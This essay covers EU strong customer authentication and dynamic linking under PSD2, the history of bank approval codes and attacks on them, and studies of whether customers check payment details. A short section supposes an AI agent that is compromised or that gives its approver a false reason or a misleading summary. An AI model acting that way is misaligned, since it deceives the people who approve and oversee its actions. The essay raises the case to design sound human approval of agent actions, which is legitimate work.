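# Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking in European payments as a precedent for approving AI agent actions

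## How a remote payment is approved and where the approval can go wrong

European Union law requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for electronic payments. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two independent elements, drawn from something they know (a password), something they possess (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For remote payments, roughly those that start on the internet or a phone, the law also requires dynamic linking, under which the payer sees the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. Because dynamic linking limits what is approved, while an ordinary login only establishes who may act, it is an obvious model for software that acts for a person. This includes AI agents in particular, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions for a user through tools.

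The duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2, which dates from November 2015. Parliament and Council, the EU's legislators, left the detail to technical standards, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts and the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts. The Commission adopted these standards in November 2017 as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), and they have applied since 14 September 2019. A successor to PSD2 is close to adoption. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), a trade-press report, gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date of Parliament's vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the start date for most of the new rules.

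### One purchase, two routes

For example, a payer wants to buy a €120 set of books from an online bookshop. The bookshop is the payee, the intended recipient of the money. Payment service providers (PSPs) move the money between them. These are the banks and other licensed firms that hold accounts, issue cards or execute payments.

Suppose she pays by card. She enters her card number on the bookshop's checkout page and submits it. The bookshop has its own PSP, the acquirer, which accepts card payments for it. The shop's side sends the amount and the shop's name over the card network to the issuer, the PSP that gave her the card. The issuer then asks her to authenticate. Typically her bank's app opens, shows €120 and the shop's name, and prompts her for a fingerprint. The issuer checks the result and returns proof of authentication to the shop's side, which then asks the issuer to approve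 the payment itself. The issuer checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. If it approves, the shop ships the books, and the money moves from the issuer to the acquirer to the shop, often a day or more later.

To pay by bank transfer, the payer logs in to her own bank, types the bookshop's name, its account number and €120, checks the order on the screen and authenticates. Her bank verifies the code, debits her account and sends the money to the bookshop's bank, which credits the shop. An ordinary transfer must arrive by the end of the next business day. Under the rules of the European Parliament and Council, a bank that pays into the account with the given number has executed the order correctly, whatever name the payer typed.

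The payer cannot revoke a transfer once her bank has received the order, or a card payment once she has given the shop her consent. PSD2 makes exceptions for direct debits and payments scheduled for a later date, but normally her approval is the last point at which she can stop the payment.

### Who acts, what they agree to, what happens

People often confuse authentication, consent and execution when they talk about approving a payment. Authentication is the procedure by which a payment service provider (PSP) verifies a user's identity or the valid use of an instrument such as a card. Consent is the payer's agreement to a particular payment, without which the payment does not count as authorised. Execution comes next, when the PSPs transfer the money. The card industry adds to the confusion by using "authorisation" to mean the approval that the issuing bank gives the shop, rather than the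 payer's consent.

Authentication, consent and correct execution can each be missing while the other two are present. A thief who has the payer's phone and has watched her enter her PIN will pass authentication without her consent. When she buys a €9 paperback herself, the bank may skip SCA even though she has consented to the payment. If a software fault then makes the bank send €90, the execution is wrong despite her valid consent. The European Parliament and Council also separate the three in their rules on evidence. If a payer denies having authorised a payment, the PSP's record that somebody used her card or app does not necessarily prove that she authorised it.

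The European Commission's technical standards are less careful to distinguish identity from consent. Their first recital says the procedure should ensure that the user is "the legitimate user and therefore is giving consent for the transfer of funds". But a legitimate user may be agreeing to a different payment from the one the bank received. Dynamic linking is best understood as an attempt to justify this inference from identity to consent. If the code is valid for only one amount and one payee, it provides some evidence of what the user agreed to as well as who she is.

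### Codes, hashes and signatures

A one-time code is a short number that the bank accepts once. Either the bank generates it at random and sends it to the payer's phone, or a device computes it from a secret shared with the bank and a counter or the time. The code shows that somebody had the phone or the device. The digits don't depend on the amount or the payee, such as €120 and a bookshop. The bank can still tie the code to one order by storing the two together and refusing the code for any other order. If it doesn't, anyone who obtains an unused code can use it to approve a different payment.

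A hash is a fixed-length value, say 256 bits, that a public function H computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing €120 to €121 gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. For a good function, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. A hash therefore helps to detect a change, provided the correct hash comes from a trustworthy source. Because anyone can compute H, the hash doesn't show who approved the text.

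A message authentication code (MAC) brings in a secret. The payer's device and the bank share a key k. The device computes

t = MAC(k, m)

where m is the order, for example the amount followed by the shop's account number. The bank recomputes the value from the order it has received and accepts only if the two agree. Someone who alters m on the way would need k to produce a matching t. The message also has to contain something fresh, such as a counter or a random number from the bank, because otherwise two identical payments would yield the same code and a thief could replay the old one.

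If the payer has to type t by hand, the device shortens it to six or eight digits, which makes it easier to guess. With six digits, a single guess succeeds one time in a million. The European Commission limits consecutive failed attempts to five before a block, so a guesser's chance of success before the block is about one in 200,000. If t is a MAC, the bank also holds k and could have produced t itself, so in a dispute t alone cannot prove to an outsider that the payer approved anything.

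A digital signature does not need a shared secret. The payer's device holds a private key and the bank holds the matching public key. The device computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)), and the bank uses the public key to check that s is a valid signature for m. Because the bank does not have the private key, it cannot create the signature itself.

The European Commission prescribes none of these techniques and gives one-time passwords and digital signatures as examples of acceptable ones. In an answer to a question about the technical standards, the European Banking Authority restated that an authentication code must reveal nothing about the elements behind it if disclosed, and that nobody must be able to forge a code or derive a new one from earlier ones. These requirements cover the strength of the code but not the choice of what goes into m, and a strong code over the wrong m is of little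 use. Binding an approval means making it cryptographically valid for one stated content, so that any change to that content voids it.

### Four ways for €120 to go astray

D is the payment shown on the payer's screen, C is the payment that the code or signature covers, and E is the payment that the payment service providers (PSPs) execute. If the payer means to send €120 to a bookshop, the process has worked when D, C and E are all that payment.

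**What is shown.** Malware on her phone changes the outgoing order to pay €1,200 to a thief's account, while the screen still shows €120 and the bookshop. The bank asks her to approve the order it has received. She approves what she sees, and her phone produces a valid signature over the thief's order. C and E agree, but D is false. The cryptography worked as designed, so a longer key would not have helped. A trusted display does help, because its content comes from a party other than the one that might alter the transaction.

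Placing and approving an order on the same phone is therefore harder to secure. The European Commission permits it if the PSP takes precautions, including separate secure environments for the software and mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the device. These precautions lower the risk, but the payer still has no second screen to compare with the first. The risk is current, as The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026) lists mobile malware among the techniques that the European Payments Council, an industry body, describes in its latest survey of threats.

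**What the code covers.** An approval can also go wrong when the phone displays the payment correctly. Suppose a customer's phone shows €120, the bookshop's name and a one-time code, and she types the code into her browser. If the bank accepts that code for any payment in the session, malware in the browser can intercept the code and submit it with an order to pay a thief €1,200. The attack works because nothing ties the code to the payment she saw.

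If the code covers only the amount, the thief cannot raise the payment to €1,200 but can still divert the €120. If it covers only the payee, someone who has broken into the shop's checkout can raise the price. The European rule prevents both by requiring a code valid for one amount and one payee, but it does not protect other details of the order. A thief who changes only the delivery address can still receive the books, because the code remains valid and the bookshop is paid its €120.

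Even if the customer sees and signs a payment of €120 to a bookshop, the bank can execute something else. Its server might check the signature against one copy of the order but take the amount from another, which a bug or a dishonest employee has changed. A network fault might also make the system run the order twice. The signature protects the payment only if the software checks it against the order about to run and accepts it only once.

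The European Commission requires that a PSP accept a code only once, and that the code match the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. In a dispute, the European Parliament and Council require the PSP to prove that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical breakdown affected it. They also prohibit a payment initiation service, a licensed firm that places an order at the payer's bank on the payer's behalf, from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction.

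**What the payer believes.** Finally, an approval can go wrong even when D, C and E match exactly. Suppose the payer receives an e-mail in the bookshop's name saying that the shop has changed banks and giving a new account number. She enters the number, the screen shows it correctly, the signature covers it, and the bank pays into the account, which belongs to a thief. Or a caller posing as her bank's security staff persuades her to make a transfer to keep her money safe. Comparing display, code and execution cannot catch either fraud, because the payer is mistaken about whose account it is or why she is paying.

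This is manipulation of the payer, known in Britain as authorised push payment fraud. The Paypers, reporting the European Payments Council's findings, says criminals exploit legitimate authentication processes and combine them with tricks such as impersonating bank employees. Better authentication helps little when the genuine customer completes it on the fraudster's behalf.

The e-mail case partly resembles a false display, because the screen may well show the bookshop's name next to the thief's account number. But the bank is only repeating what the payer typed, and nobody has tampered with anything between her and the bank. Catching the fraud requires information from outside the order, such as the name of the account's real holder or the pattern of the payment. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes how the coming regulation extends checks of that name to more transfers. The European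 Commission already obliges PSPs to monitor transactions for known fraud scenarios, with or without a valid code.

### The same path with an AI agent on it

The steps stay the same when an AI agent enters the payment details instead of the payer. The agent prepares an action, a person approves it, and software executes it. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes an agent that searches shops for a product of a given category, colour, size and price, creates the order when it finds one, and starts the payment without further input from the user. Protocols for such payments began to appear in 2025. In the firm's reading of PSD2, consent and authentication are again separate questions. A contract can let the payer consent in advance to a series of payments within criteria she has set, but SCA is much harder to accommodate because its methods are tied so closely to the payer in person.

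Each of the four failures has a counterpart when a person approves an AI agent's action. The agent that fills in the order may also write the summary the person reads, so a compromised agent controls both. The approval may cover the words "buy the books" but leave out the price, the seller and the delivery address. The software may run a command other than the approved one, or run the approved one twice. And the person may approve a correctly described action because the agent gave a false reason for it.

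Payments are easier to check than most other agent actions because much of the possible harm depends on two details, the amount and the payee, and both fit on a small screen. There is no obvious equivalent for deleting files, accepting a contract or writing to 400 customers. How far the European rule can serve as a model depends on whether someone can work out which details an approval must cover for each kind of action, and whether people will read those details before approving.

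## Before the rule: bank codes tied to a single payment, 2000 to 2012

Some European banks tied approval codes to single payments years before PSD2 required it. They moved to these codes in stages, usually because thieves had found a way around the previous kind.

### Codes on paper

German online banking has used a second factor from the start, as Haupert explains in his doctoral thesis, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019). Customers can log in with just a username and password, but they need the second factor to confirm a transfer. For years, this was a paper list of transaction numbers, or TANs, that the bank sent by post. The customer typed in one TAN per payment and crossed it off.

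The sheet stops a thief who has only her password. But any unused TAN approves any payment, so a thief can get what he needs by phishing. He e-mails her in the bank's name with a link to a copy of the bank's website, where he asks for her password and a couple of TANs. He can then use them whenever he likes.

Numbered lists, or iTANs, made stolen codes harder to use. Each code had a position on the sheet, and the bank chose which position to ask for, such as number 47. A thief who had obtained three codes from a sheet of 100 had a 3% chance of holding the right one.

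The thief can get around this by working in real time, as Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson point out in *Optimised to Fail* (2009), a Cambridge study of bank card readers. While the customer is on the fake website, the thief starts a payment at the real bank. When the bank asks for code 47, the fake website asks her for the same code, and the thief passes her answer to the bank seconds later. Some banks gave customers electronic tokens that generate one-time passwords, but these fail in the same way because the password is still valid when the thief passes it on.

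None of these codes depends on the payment, yet banks were slow to stop using paper codes. Bitkom's *Online-Banking* (2015), a guide from the German digital industry association, still has a section on iTAN among the current methods.

### Malware in the browser

A careful customer might at least spot a fake website, but the evidence suggests that many customers are not careful. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), a study at the Technical University of Berlin, found that only 40% of participants looked for an encrypted connection and that 76% would have clicked through a warning about the site's security certificate.

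Malware in the browser removes even these clues, because the customer is on her bank's real website. The browser decrypts the bank's pages, displays them and sends back what she types. Malware inside it can therefore change her payment order before encryption and the bank's reply after decryption, which the encrypted connection can't prevent even when it works correctly.

This produces the false display described earlier. She orders a €120 payment to the bookshop, but the bank receives an order to pay a thief €1,200. The malware changes the details back on the bank's confirmation page before she sees them, so she enters code 47. *An easy target for hackers* (2015), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), gives the same account of modern banking malware, in which the victim uses a TAN to confirm a transfer that appears correct and doesn't notice the change.

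A stronger login, even one that requires a token and a fingerprint, does not help, because the real customer will pass it and the malware can act afterwards. *Online Banking* (Van den Ende and Hendrickx, 2009), a University of Amsterdam student project with fraud data from a corporate partner, concluded that most authentication methods then in use were inadequate against the latest malware of this kind.

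### What you see is what you sign

Banks turned to a principle from work on digital signatures. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen posed it as a question in the title of their 1998 article, "WYSIWYS? What you see is what you sign?" People can't read the bits that a signature covers, so the signer has to rely on a screen to turn them into words and figures.

*User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) describes how the principle was applied in online banking. The customer enters the payment on her computer, which sends it to the bank. The bank sends the most important details and a one-time code over a secure channel to a separate device she holds. She compares the details with what she entered and, if they match, types the code into the computer.

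This can work even on a computer that a thief fully controls, but it needs both binding and a trusted display. Drimer and colleagues consider one robust version to be an electronic signature device with a trustworthy display, a secure way for the customer to approve, and tamper-resistant storage for the signing key. EU law on electronic signatures had anticipated such devices, but they typically cost $100 or more, so banks with millions of customers looked for something cheaper.

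### Codes by text message

Most customers already had a mobile phone, and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes how banks used it as a second screen. The bank receives the payment order and texts the customer the amount, the destination account and a code. The customer copies the code into her browser only if the amount and account are right.

The bank stores the code with the payment order. Its message reaches the customer over the mobile network, on a device that the malware on her computer doesn't control. If the malware has changed €120 to €1,200, the message shows €1,200. Alzomai and colleagues consider the method secure for a customer who reads the message, however badly infected her computer is.

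Thieves responded by targeting the phone number. Drimer and colleagues recount a case from South Africa, where criminals had obtained the online banking credentials of the chief financial officer of the Novalis Ubuntu Institute. One of them went to a mobile phone shop, posed as her driver, and showed a counterfeit ID. He gave the shop the number of a female accomplice, who impersonated the officer, and got a new SIM card for the officer's number. He then emptied the institute's account of R90,460, about £6,000. Researchers at IBM, which sells software against banking malware, found malware that made a visit to a shop unnecessary. It stole the victim's login details and changed the mobile number in her online banking account, so that the codes went to the thieves.

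In both attacks, the bank's message was accurate, but someone other than the customer read it. In other attacks, the customer read an accurate message and approved the payment anyway. IBM describes malware that displayed a notice after login about an upgraded security system. The notice invited customers to practise with a transfer to a "fictitious" account, confirmed with a real code.

The phone also stops being a separate screen once the customer does her banking on it. In 2015 researchers at FAU demonstrated this with a bank's app for transfers and a companion app that displayed the codes, both on one phone. The user ordered a transfer of €0.10 to the tax office, and the details in the code app appeared to be correct. Only the account statement revealed that €13.37 had gone to Vincent Haupert, one of the researchers. (Whether banks could go on using text messages under PSD2 became a separate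 argument after 2019.)

### Card readers, and what the customer thinks she is typing

British banks instead began sending customers free handheld readers that had a keypad and a small display and worked with the chip on an ordinary debit card. Online banking fraud in the UK was rising at the time, and cost £21.4 million in the first half of 2008, 185% more than in the same period of 2007. The readers' specification, the Chip Authentication Programme (CAP), was secret. Drimer and colleagues worked it out by recording the traffic between cards and readers and building imitations of both, and they checked their results by entering codes they had generated into real bank websites.

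The customer inserts her card, types her PIN and gets a code that depends on the payment, at least in principle. The card shares a secret key k with the bank and computes, slightly simplified,

t = MAC(k, a, n, c)

where a is a field for an amount, n is a field for another number, and c is a counter that goes up with each use. The reader discards most of t, so that the customer has only a short number to type. It has three modes, which differ in what goes into a and n.

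| Mode | a | n | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 0 | 0 | Nothing about the payment |
| Respond | 0 | A number shown on the bank's website | Whatever the bank put into that number |
| Sign | The amount | The payee's account number | Amount and payee |

Each bank chose which modes to use, and NatWest used only respond. For a transfer, its website showed four random digits followed by the last four digits of the payee's account number. The code therefore did not depend on the amount, and malware could change £120 to £1,200 without invalidating it. The code also did not depend on the rest of the account number, so a thief whose account ended in the same four digits could take the payment. Customers were protected only if they knew what the last four digits meant and compared them with the account they wanted to pay, which the bank had not made clear.

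Barclays used sign mode for payments, and its codes covered both the amount and the account number. The customer typed both numbers into the reader herself, which is arguably better than reading them off a screen because she has to handle every digit. But when the reader prompted for the account number, its display read only "REF:". If a fake website asked her to type in a "reference" and a figure to complete a security check, she would generate the code the thief needed, and nothing on the reader would show that she was approving a payment to a stranger. Drimer and colleagues consider this attack likely to work, although they did not test it on customers.

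The formula has a related weakness. If a is zero, a sign code for account number n is identical to a respond code for the challenge n. A thief could ask a customer to make a £0 "test transaction", which sounds harmless, and use the resulting code to approve something else. The practical risk was low at the time because only the Barclays reader accepted £0 and Barclays did not use respond mode. But it is a good example of how a customer can misunderstand what the bank's software will take a code to mean.

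The same card and PIN also worked in shops, where the customer puts her card into someone else's machine. A tampered shop terminal could request a Barclays sign code for any account and amount while she thought she was paying for groceries. Nothing in the code came fresh from the bank, so the thief could keep it until he had tricked her out of her login details, provided she hadn't logged in herself in the meantime. NatWest's four random digits made this harder, but four digits are not many. If the terminal collects codes for 100 different values, and the thief later requests 100 challenges from the bank's website, the chance of at least one match is

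1 − (1 − 100/10,000)^100 ≈ 63%.

Drimer and colleagues thought that the basic idea of CAP was sound and that most of these flaws came from trying to save money and keystrokes. The German version of the reader avoided several of them. Its challenge began with a prefix that changed the prompts on the display, so the customer saw "account number" where the Barclays reader showed "REF:". The prefix also went into the calculation, so a code generated for one purpose could not be used for another. The challenge could also include up to seven random digits from the bank.

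### Bigger displays

To spare customers from typing payment details into the device, the bank can send them another way. Some German readers have light sensors that the customer holds against a flickering pattern on her computer screen. A system from Cronto, a British company, shows a coloured barcode containing the encrypted payment details. The customer photographs it with her phone or a dedicated device, reads the full payment there and gets a code to type in. Because nobody has to type the account number, it doesn't need to be cut to four digits. Drimer and colleagues recommend this approach as one way to repair CAP. Their paper discloses that Cronto employed Murdoch part-time.

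These devices had problems too. Rötting and colleagues report a high rate of failed transmissions with chipTAN, the German system of card readers. With an optical device, the customer goes back to reading details rather than entering them. Kiljan and colleagues object that this makes her process the same information twice and makes her an unnecessary weak point. They propose that she enter the critical details on the trusted device from the start, a scheme they call "what you enter is what you sign".

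Connecting the card reader to the computer by cable also saves the customer typing. *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) analysed a USB-connected reader from a large Dutch bank, with its own display and keypad. Malware on the computer could get the card to sign payments that the customer had not approved, because the signature didn't depend on what the customer did after reading the display. A reader like this could be a very strong defence against malware in the browser if the signature required the customer's approval on the device.

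### Do people notice a changed account number?

All of these methods assume that customers compare the payment shown on the device with the one they intended. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) describes the first experiment to test this assumption for text messages, run at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Participants made payments at a simulated online bank and confirmed them with codes sent by text message. In some payments, the account number in the message differed from the one the participant had entered.

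According to Finextra's trade-press report *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, 21% of obvious attacks, which changed five or more digits of the account number, succeeded, compared with 61% of stealthy attacks, which changed only one. The researchers' 2010 paper gives the same rates but describes the obvious attack as a change to half of the digits. It doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the rates are.

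The 21% probably matters more than the 61%. To carry out a stealthy attack, a thief must control an account whose number differs from the payee's in a single digit, and an eight-digit number allows only 72 of those. Real malware can carry out the obvious attack against anybody, and about one in five of these attacks still succeeded. The researchers expected the problem to get worse as banks moved to the much longer International Bank Account Number (IBAN). They also expected people who make many payments to get tired of checking.

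Their own solution had the phone do the comparison. The customer photographs the payment details on her computer screen, and software on the phone reads the picture and checks it against the text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the software read the picture correctly 49 times. But the software cannot detect the fraud if the malware also shows the thief's account number on the computer screen, because the photograph then matches the message.

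Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, tested this kind of attack by asking 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same type of code they used with their own bank. In the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the fraudulent details on the confirmation page. Many participants compared their device with the confirmation page instead of the invoice, saw that they matched, and approved the payment. A majority did not check at all. Participants with a technical background were less likely to be fooled.

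Banks' own websites can encourage the mistake by showing payment details on the confirmation page, which gives customers a convenient but wrong thing to compare with. In April 2019, Haupert and Gabert found that one German savings bank showed the full details there to customers who used text messages or an app, but not to those who used a card reader.

In the Berlin study, Rötting and colleagues found that 28% of participants used a TAN without checking the amount or the IBAN. That is well below the majority in Haupert and Gabert's experiment, but the studies differ in participants, tasks and methods, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend. In all the studies, at least a substantial minority of participants approved a payment without checking it properly.

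How far this carries over to real banking is uncertain. Banks rarely if ever share the results of their own tests, according to *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects* (2016), and academics usually recruit students, teachers and other researchers. People may be less careful with pretend money than with their own. But if technical knowledge helps, as Haupert and Gabert found, highly educated participants may do better than the average customer.

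### Where opinion stood in 2012

In 2012 researchers had the Australian results but not the German ones. They had good reason to think that a code must depend on the payment, because every code that did not was open to real-time phishing and to malware in the browser. They were less sure that tying the code to the payment was enough. AlZomai and colleagues had concluded in 2008 that confirming each payment over a separate channel stopped some attacks but left customers open to other obvious ones.

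Banks sometimes acted as if a valid code proved that the customer had agreed to the payment. Barclays raised its transaction limit from £1,000 to £10,000 after it introduced its card readers. Drimer and colleagues complained that in British disputes over card payments, a bank only had to claim that a machine had read the chip and that someone had entered the PIN, and they expected the same to happen in online banking. The Australian group argued that banks could not reasonably hold customers responsible for every payment confirmed with a code if a significant share of customers could not use the method correctly. A valid code could show that someone had approved a particular amount and account number, but whether the customer had agreed to them depended on what her screen had shown and whether she had read it.

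## The rule of 2018: a code valid for one amount and one payee

European regulators began to turn these bank practices into common rules in January 2013, when the European Central Bank (ECB) released recommendations from the SecuRe Pay forum, a voluntary initiative of authorities from across the European Economic Area (ECB, 2013). The general principle of the ECB's *Recommendations for the security of internet payments* (2013) was that SCA should protect both the initiation of internet payments and access to sensitive payment data. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on the same subject on 19 December 2014, and they took effect on 1 August 2015, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *PSD2 EBA consults on strong customer authentication and common and secure communication* (2016).

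PSD2 made SCA a legal duty later in 2015. Article 97(1) requires SCA when the payer accesses her account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else at a distance that may carry a risk of fraud. For remote payments, Article 97(2) also requires the authentication to include "elements which dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee".

The dynamic linking duty covers only payments. A customer who changes the mobile number registered with her bank presumably needs SCA under Article 97(1), but Article 97(2) does not require the bank to tie her approval to the new number. This gap matters because the malware that IBM found changed the registered number.

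Payments at a shop counter do not require dynamic linking either. The Smart Payment Association, an industry body, asked about a customer who starts a bank transfer by holding her phone to a shop's terminal. The European Commission treated this as a proximity payment, and so outside the requirement, in an answer the EBA published as *Clarification of remote payment for dynamic linking*. The association had noted that EMV, the standard for payment card chips, provided only for signing the amount. Leaving out the payee is easier to defend in a shop, where the customer can usually see who she is paying.

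### One device or two

PSD2 did not specify how a bank should link an approval to a payment, including whether the payer needed a second device. The EBA asked for views in a discussion paper, *DP on future RTS on strong customer and secure communication under PSD2* (2015), with a deadline of 8 February 2016. It already had doubts about phones, which PayTechLaw's *Strong Customer Authentication under PSD 2 in the View of the EBA* summarises. The elements of SCA have to be independent of each other, which is difficult if the phone the customer banks on also stores her credentials or receives them by text message.

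The *Response to discussion on RTS on strong customer authentication and secure communication*, a reply to the EBA, called it naïve to suggest that a bank could simply send the payee's name, the account number, the amount and a code to the customer's phone. If the customer had also started the payment on that phone, the reply argued, her password would no longer be independent of the device, and the method would not even count as secure two-factor authentication. Malware on the phone could record the password and then read the code. The reply described dynamic linking as a significant challenge without cryptographic hardware and a device hardened against attack.

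The EBA's first full draft, the *Consultation Paper on the draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2016), went some way towards this position. It would have required PSPs to display the amount and payee through a channel, device or mobile app that was independent of, or segregated from, the one used to place the order. This would have changed nothing for someone who buys books on her laptop and approves the payment on her phone, but someone who does both on her phone would have needed at least a second app.

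The EBA dropped the clause from the final draft it sent to the Commission in February 2017, and amended that draft again in June (*RTS on SCA and CSC*, 2017). The Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) on 27 November 2017, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 13 March 2018.

Article 9 replaced the clause. Under its first paragraph, a breach of one element must not compromise the reliability of the others. For example, learning the payer's PIN must not help a thief extract the key from her phone. The second and third paragraphs cover "multi-purpose devices", which the European Commission describes as tablets or phones that can be used both to order a payment and to authenticate it. The law therefore provides for people doing both on one device. Besides the precautions mentioned earlier, the PSP needs a way to limit the damage if somebody tampers with the device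 anyway.

The drafters arguably gave up less than it seems. A second app would have satisfied the 2016 clause, and the FAU researchers had already defeated a pair of apps on one phone in 2015. Only requiring a second device would have guaranteed the payer a second screen, and the EBA's draft did not require one. But the final wording is still weak on the concern raised in the 2016 reply. Article 9 requires secure environments "through the software installed inside the multi-purpose device", which suggests that a PSP does not need special hardware.

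### Four conditions for one code

Article 5(1) of the technical standards turns the phrase from PSD2 into four conditions. A PSP has to meet all of them.

Under point (a), the PSP must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, which for the book purchase are €120 and the bookshop. The European Commission does not specify how prominently these details must appear or require the PSP to check that the payer read them. In the experiments described earlier, many customers approved payments without checking them properly. A bank that shows the details clearly to such customers has presumably met point (a), though the condition does little to protect them.

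Point (b) governs the generation of the code, which must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when she initiated the payment. A number printed on paper months earlier can hardly qualify, since it existed before there was an amount or a payee. A password that a token computes from the time alone can hardly qualify either.

Point (c) requires the code that the PSP accepts to correspond to the "original specific amount" and to the identity of the payee that the payer agreed to. Otherwise, a bank could generate a specific code under point (b) but check only that it had issued the code in the last five minutes, which would make the code's specificity useless. The word "original" means that the bank must compare the code with the payment the payer approved, even if the order has changed since then.

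The bank, however, sees only the order that reaches it, not what the payer agreed to. If malware changed the order on her computer, the bank takes the changed order for the original, and only the payer can notice the difference. The protection in point (c) therefore depends on the display required by point (a).

Point (d) voids the code if the amount or the payee changes at all. For a well-designed code, this already follows from points (b) and (c), but point (d) makes it clear that a PSP may not accept even a small change on the ground that the payer would not have minded. The payer normally has to authenticate again. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, objected that a second authentication would annoy consumers and cost merchants money and sales, and proposed a tolerance for changes in the amount. The Commission made separate provision for blocked amounts and batches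 of payments, but Article 5 contains no general tolerance.

### Protecting the screen as well as the code

A bank could meet all four conditions and still show the payer a false amount if malware controlled her screen. Article 5(2) addresses this by requiring PSPs to ensure the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount and the payee in every phase of the authentication, and of the information displayed to the payer from the generation of the code to its use. Outsiders must not be able to read, invent or alter these details.

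The earlier history suggests that the paragraph on the display, Article 5(2), is at least as important as the rule on the code. In the FAU demonstration, the code matched the order the bank had received and only the display was false, so a rule about codes alone would not have helped. Article 5(2) makes a false display itself a breach of the PSP's duties.

It is less clear how a PSP can comply on an ordinary phone. Article 5(2) requires measures that "ensure" the integrity of the display. For multi-purpose devices, Article 9 requires the PSP only to "mitigate" the risk that the device has been compromised, on the assumption that some devices will be. Once malware has full control of a phone, no app on that phone can guarantee what appears on the screen. The most plausible reading is that the PSP must make a false display difficult and look for signs of one. Article 2 supports this reading,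 because it requires PSPs to consider signs of malware when they monitor transactions. Supervisors would then have to decide how difficult the PSP must make a false display.

Article 4 adds requirements that apply to every authentication code, including one for a simple login. Each code must work only once and be protected against forgery, and a failed attempt must not reveal which element was wrong. Otherwise a thief without the customer's phone could try several possible passwords and learn from the error message which was correct. PSPs must also protect the communication session against eavesdropping and manipulation. A payer who has logged in to her account may stay inactive for at most five minutes.

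These requirements do not cover the amount or the payee, so a login code can fully satisfy Article 4 and still not count as approval of a €120 payment to the bookshop.

### Working through the €120 payment

Suppose the payer orders a transfer of €120 to the bookshop, and her bank uses the kind of message authentication code described earlier. Her phone and the bank share a secret key k. The law does not require this design, but it is common and easy to follow.

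When the order arrives, the bank picks a number r that it has never used before, such as 58301772. It stores r together with the amount a and the payee's account number n, and sends all three to the app on her phone. The app shows €120 and the bookshop. She approves with her fingerprint, which lets the app use k, and the app computes

t = MAC(k, a, n, r)

Shortened to six digits, the result might be 482913. (The codes here are invented for illustration.) The phone sends it to the bank.

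The bank checks the code by recomputing it from the order it is about to execute. It feeds the order's amount, account number and fresh number r into the same function with the same key, and compares the result with the code it received. If the two match and r is still unused, the bank accepts the code, marks r as used and executes the order.

A thief who gets the code 482913 before it reaches the bank, or a copy of it afterwards, could try to use it in several ways.

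| Order the bank checks | Fresh number r | Code received | Code the bank recomputes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 to the bookshop | 58301772 | 482913 | 482913 | Bank accepts |
| €1,200 to the bookshop | 58301772 | 482913 | 067254 | Bank refuses |
| €120 to the thief | 58301772 | 482913 | 731608 | Bank refuses |
| €120 to the bookshop, sent a second time | 58301772 | 482913 | 482913 | Bank refuses, because r is used up |
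| A new order of €120 to the bookshop | 90114236 | 482913 | 255041 | Bank refuses |

The second and third rows show what point (d) requires. In the fourth row, the code is mathematically correct, and the bank refuses it only because it keeps a record of the numbers it has used. In the last row, the order is the same as the first in everything that matters to the payer, but the bank has picked a new r, so the old code no longer matches.

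A real app can send t over the internet at full length, which makes an accidental match between two orders practically impossible.

This protection can fail if a bank joins the amount and the account number into a single string of digits before applying the function. An amount of 120 followed by account 04571 gives 12004571, and so does an amount of 1200 followed by account 4571. The two payments differ in both amount and payee but produce the same code, however strong k is. Designers prevent this by giving every field a fixed length or putting a separator between fields. They should also include the currency, so that a code for 120 euros is not also valid for 120 pounds.

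In every refusal in the table, the payment order was changed after the payer's phone computed the code. If malware had already replaced the order by then, the code would match the thief's payment.

### How much of the account number has to go in

The technical standards require a code specific to "the payee" but do not define how to identify one. A seller has a name, an account number and perhaps a phone number, and these can point to different people. This became a practical problem because some authentication devices have only a numeric keypad, while an IBAN also contains letters. An unnamed submitter asked the EBA whether the code could cover a meaningful part of the identifier, such as the digits of the IBAN without the letters (*Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, question 2019_4556).

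The EBA replied that a meaningful part of the identifier was sufficient. It added that the code could omit the identifier entirely if the PSP met the conditions of Article 5(1).

A code can be specific to a payee even if the payee plays no part in generating it, if the bank ties the code to the payment in its own records, as banks had long done with codes sent by text message. A random code contains no information about the bookshop, but a thief who submits it with his own account number still fails, because the bank looks up the code and finds a different payee.

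The proviso matters more when the bank relies on the calculation alone. Leaving out the letters makes little difference for a German IBAN, whose only letters are the country code. A Dutch IBAN also has four letters that identify the bank, so the digits alone do not show which bank holds the account. A thief would still need an account at another bank with the same digits, which would be very hard to arrange.

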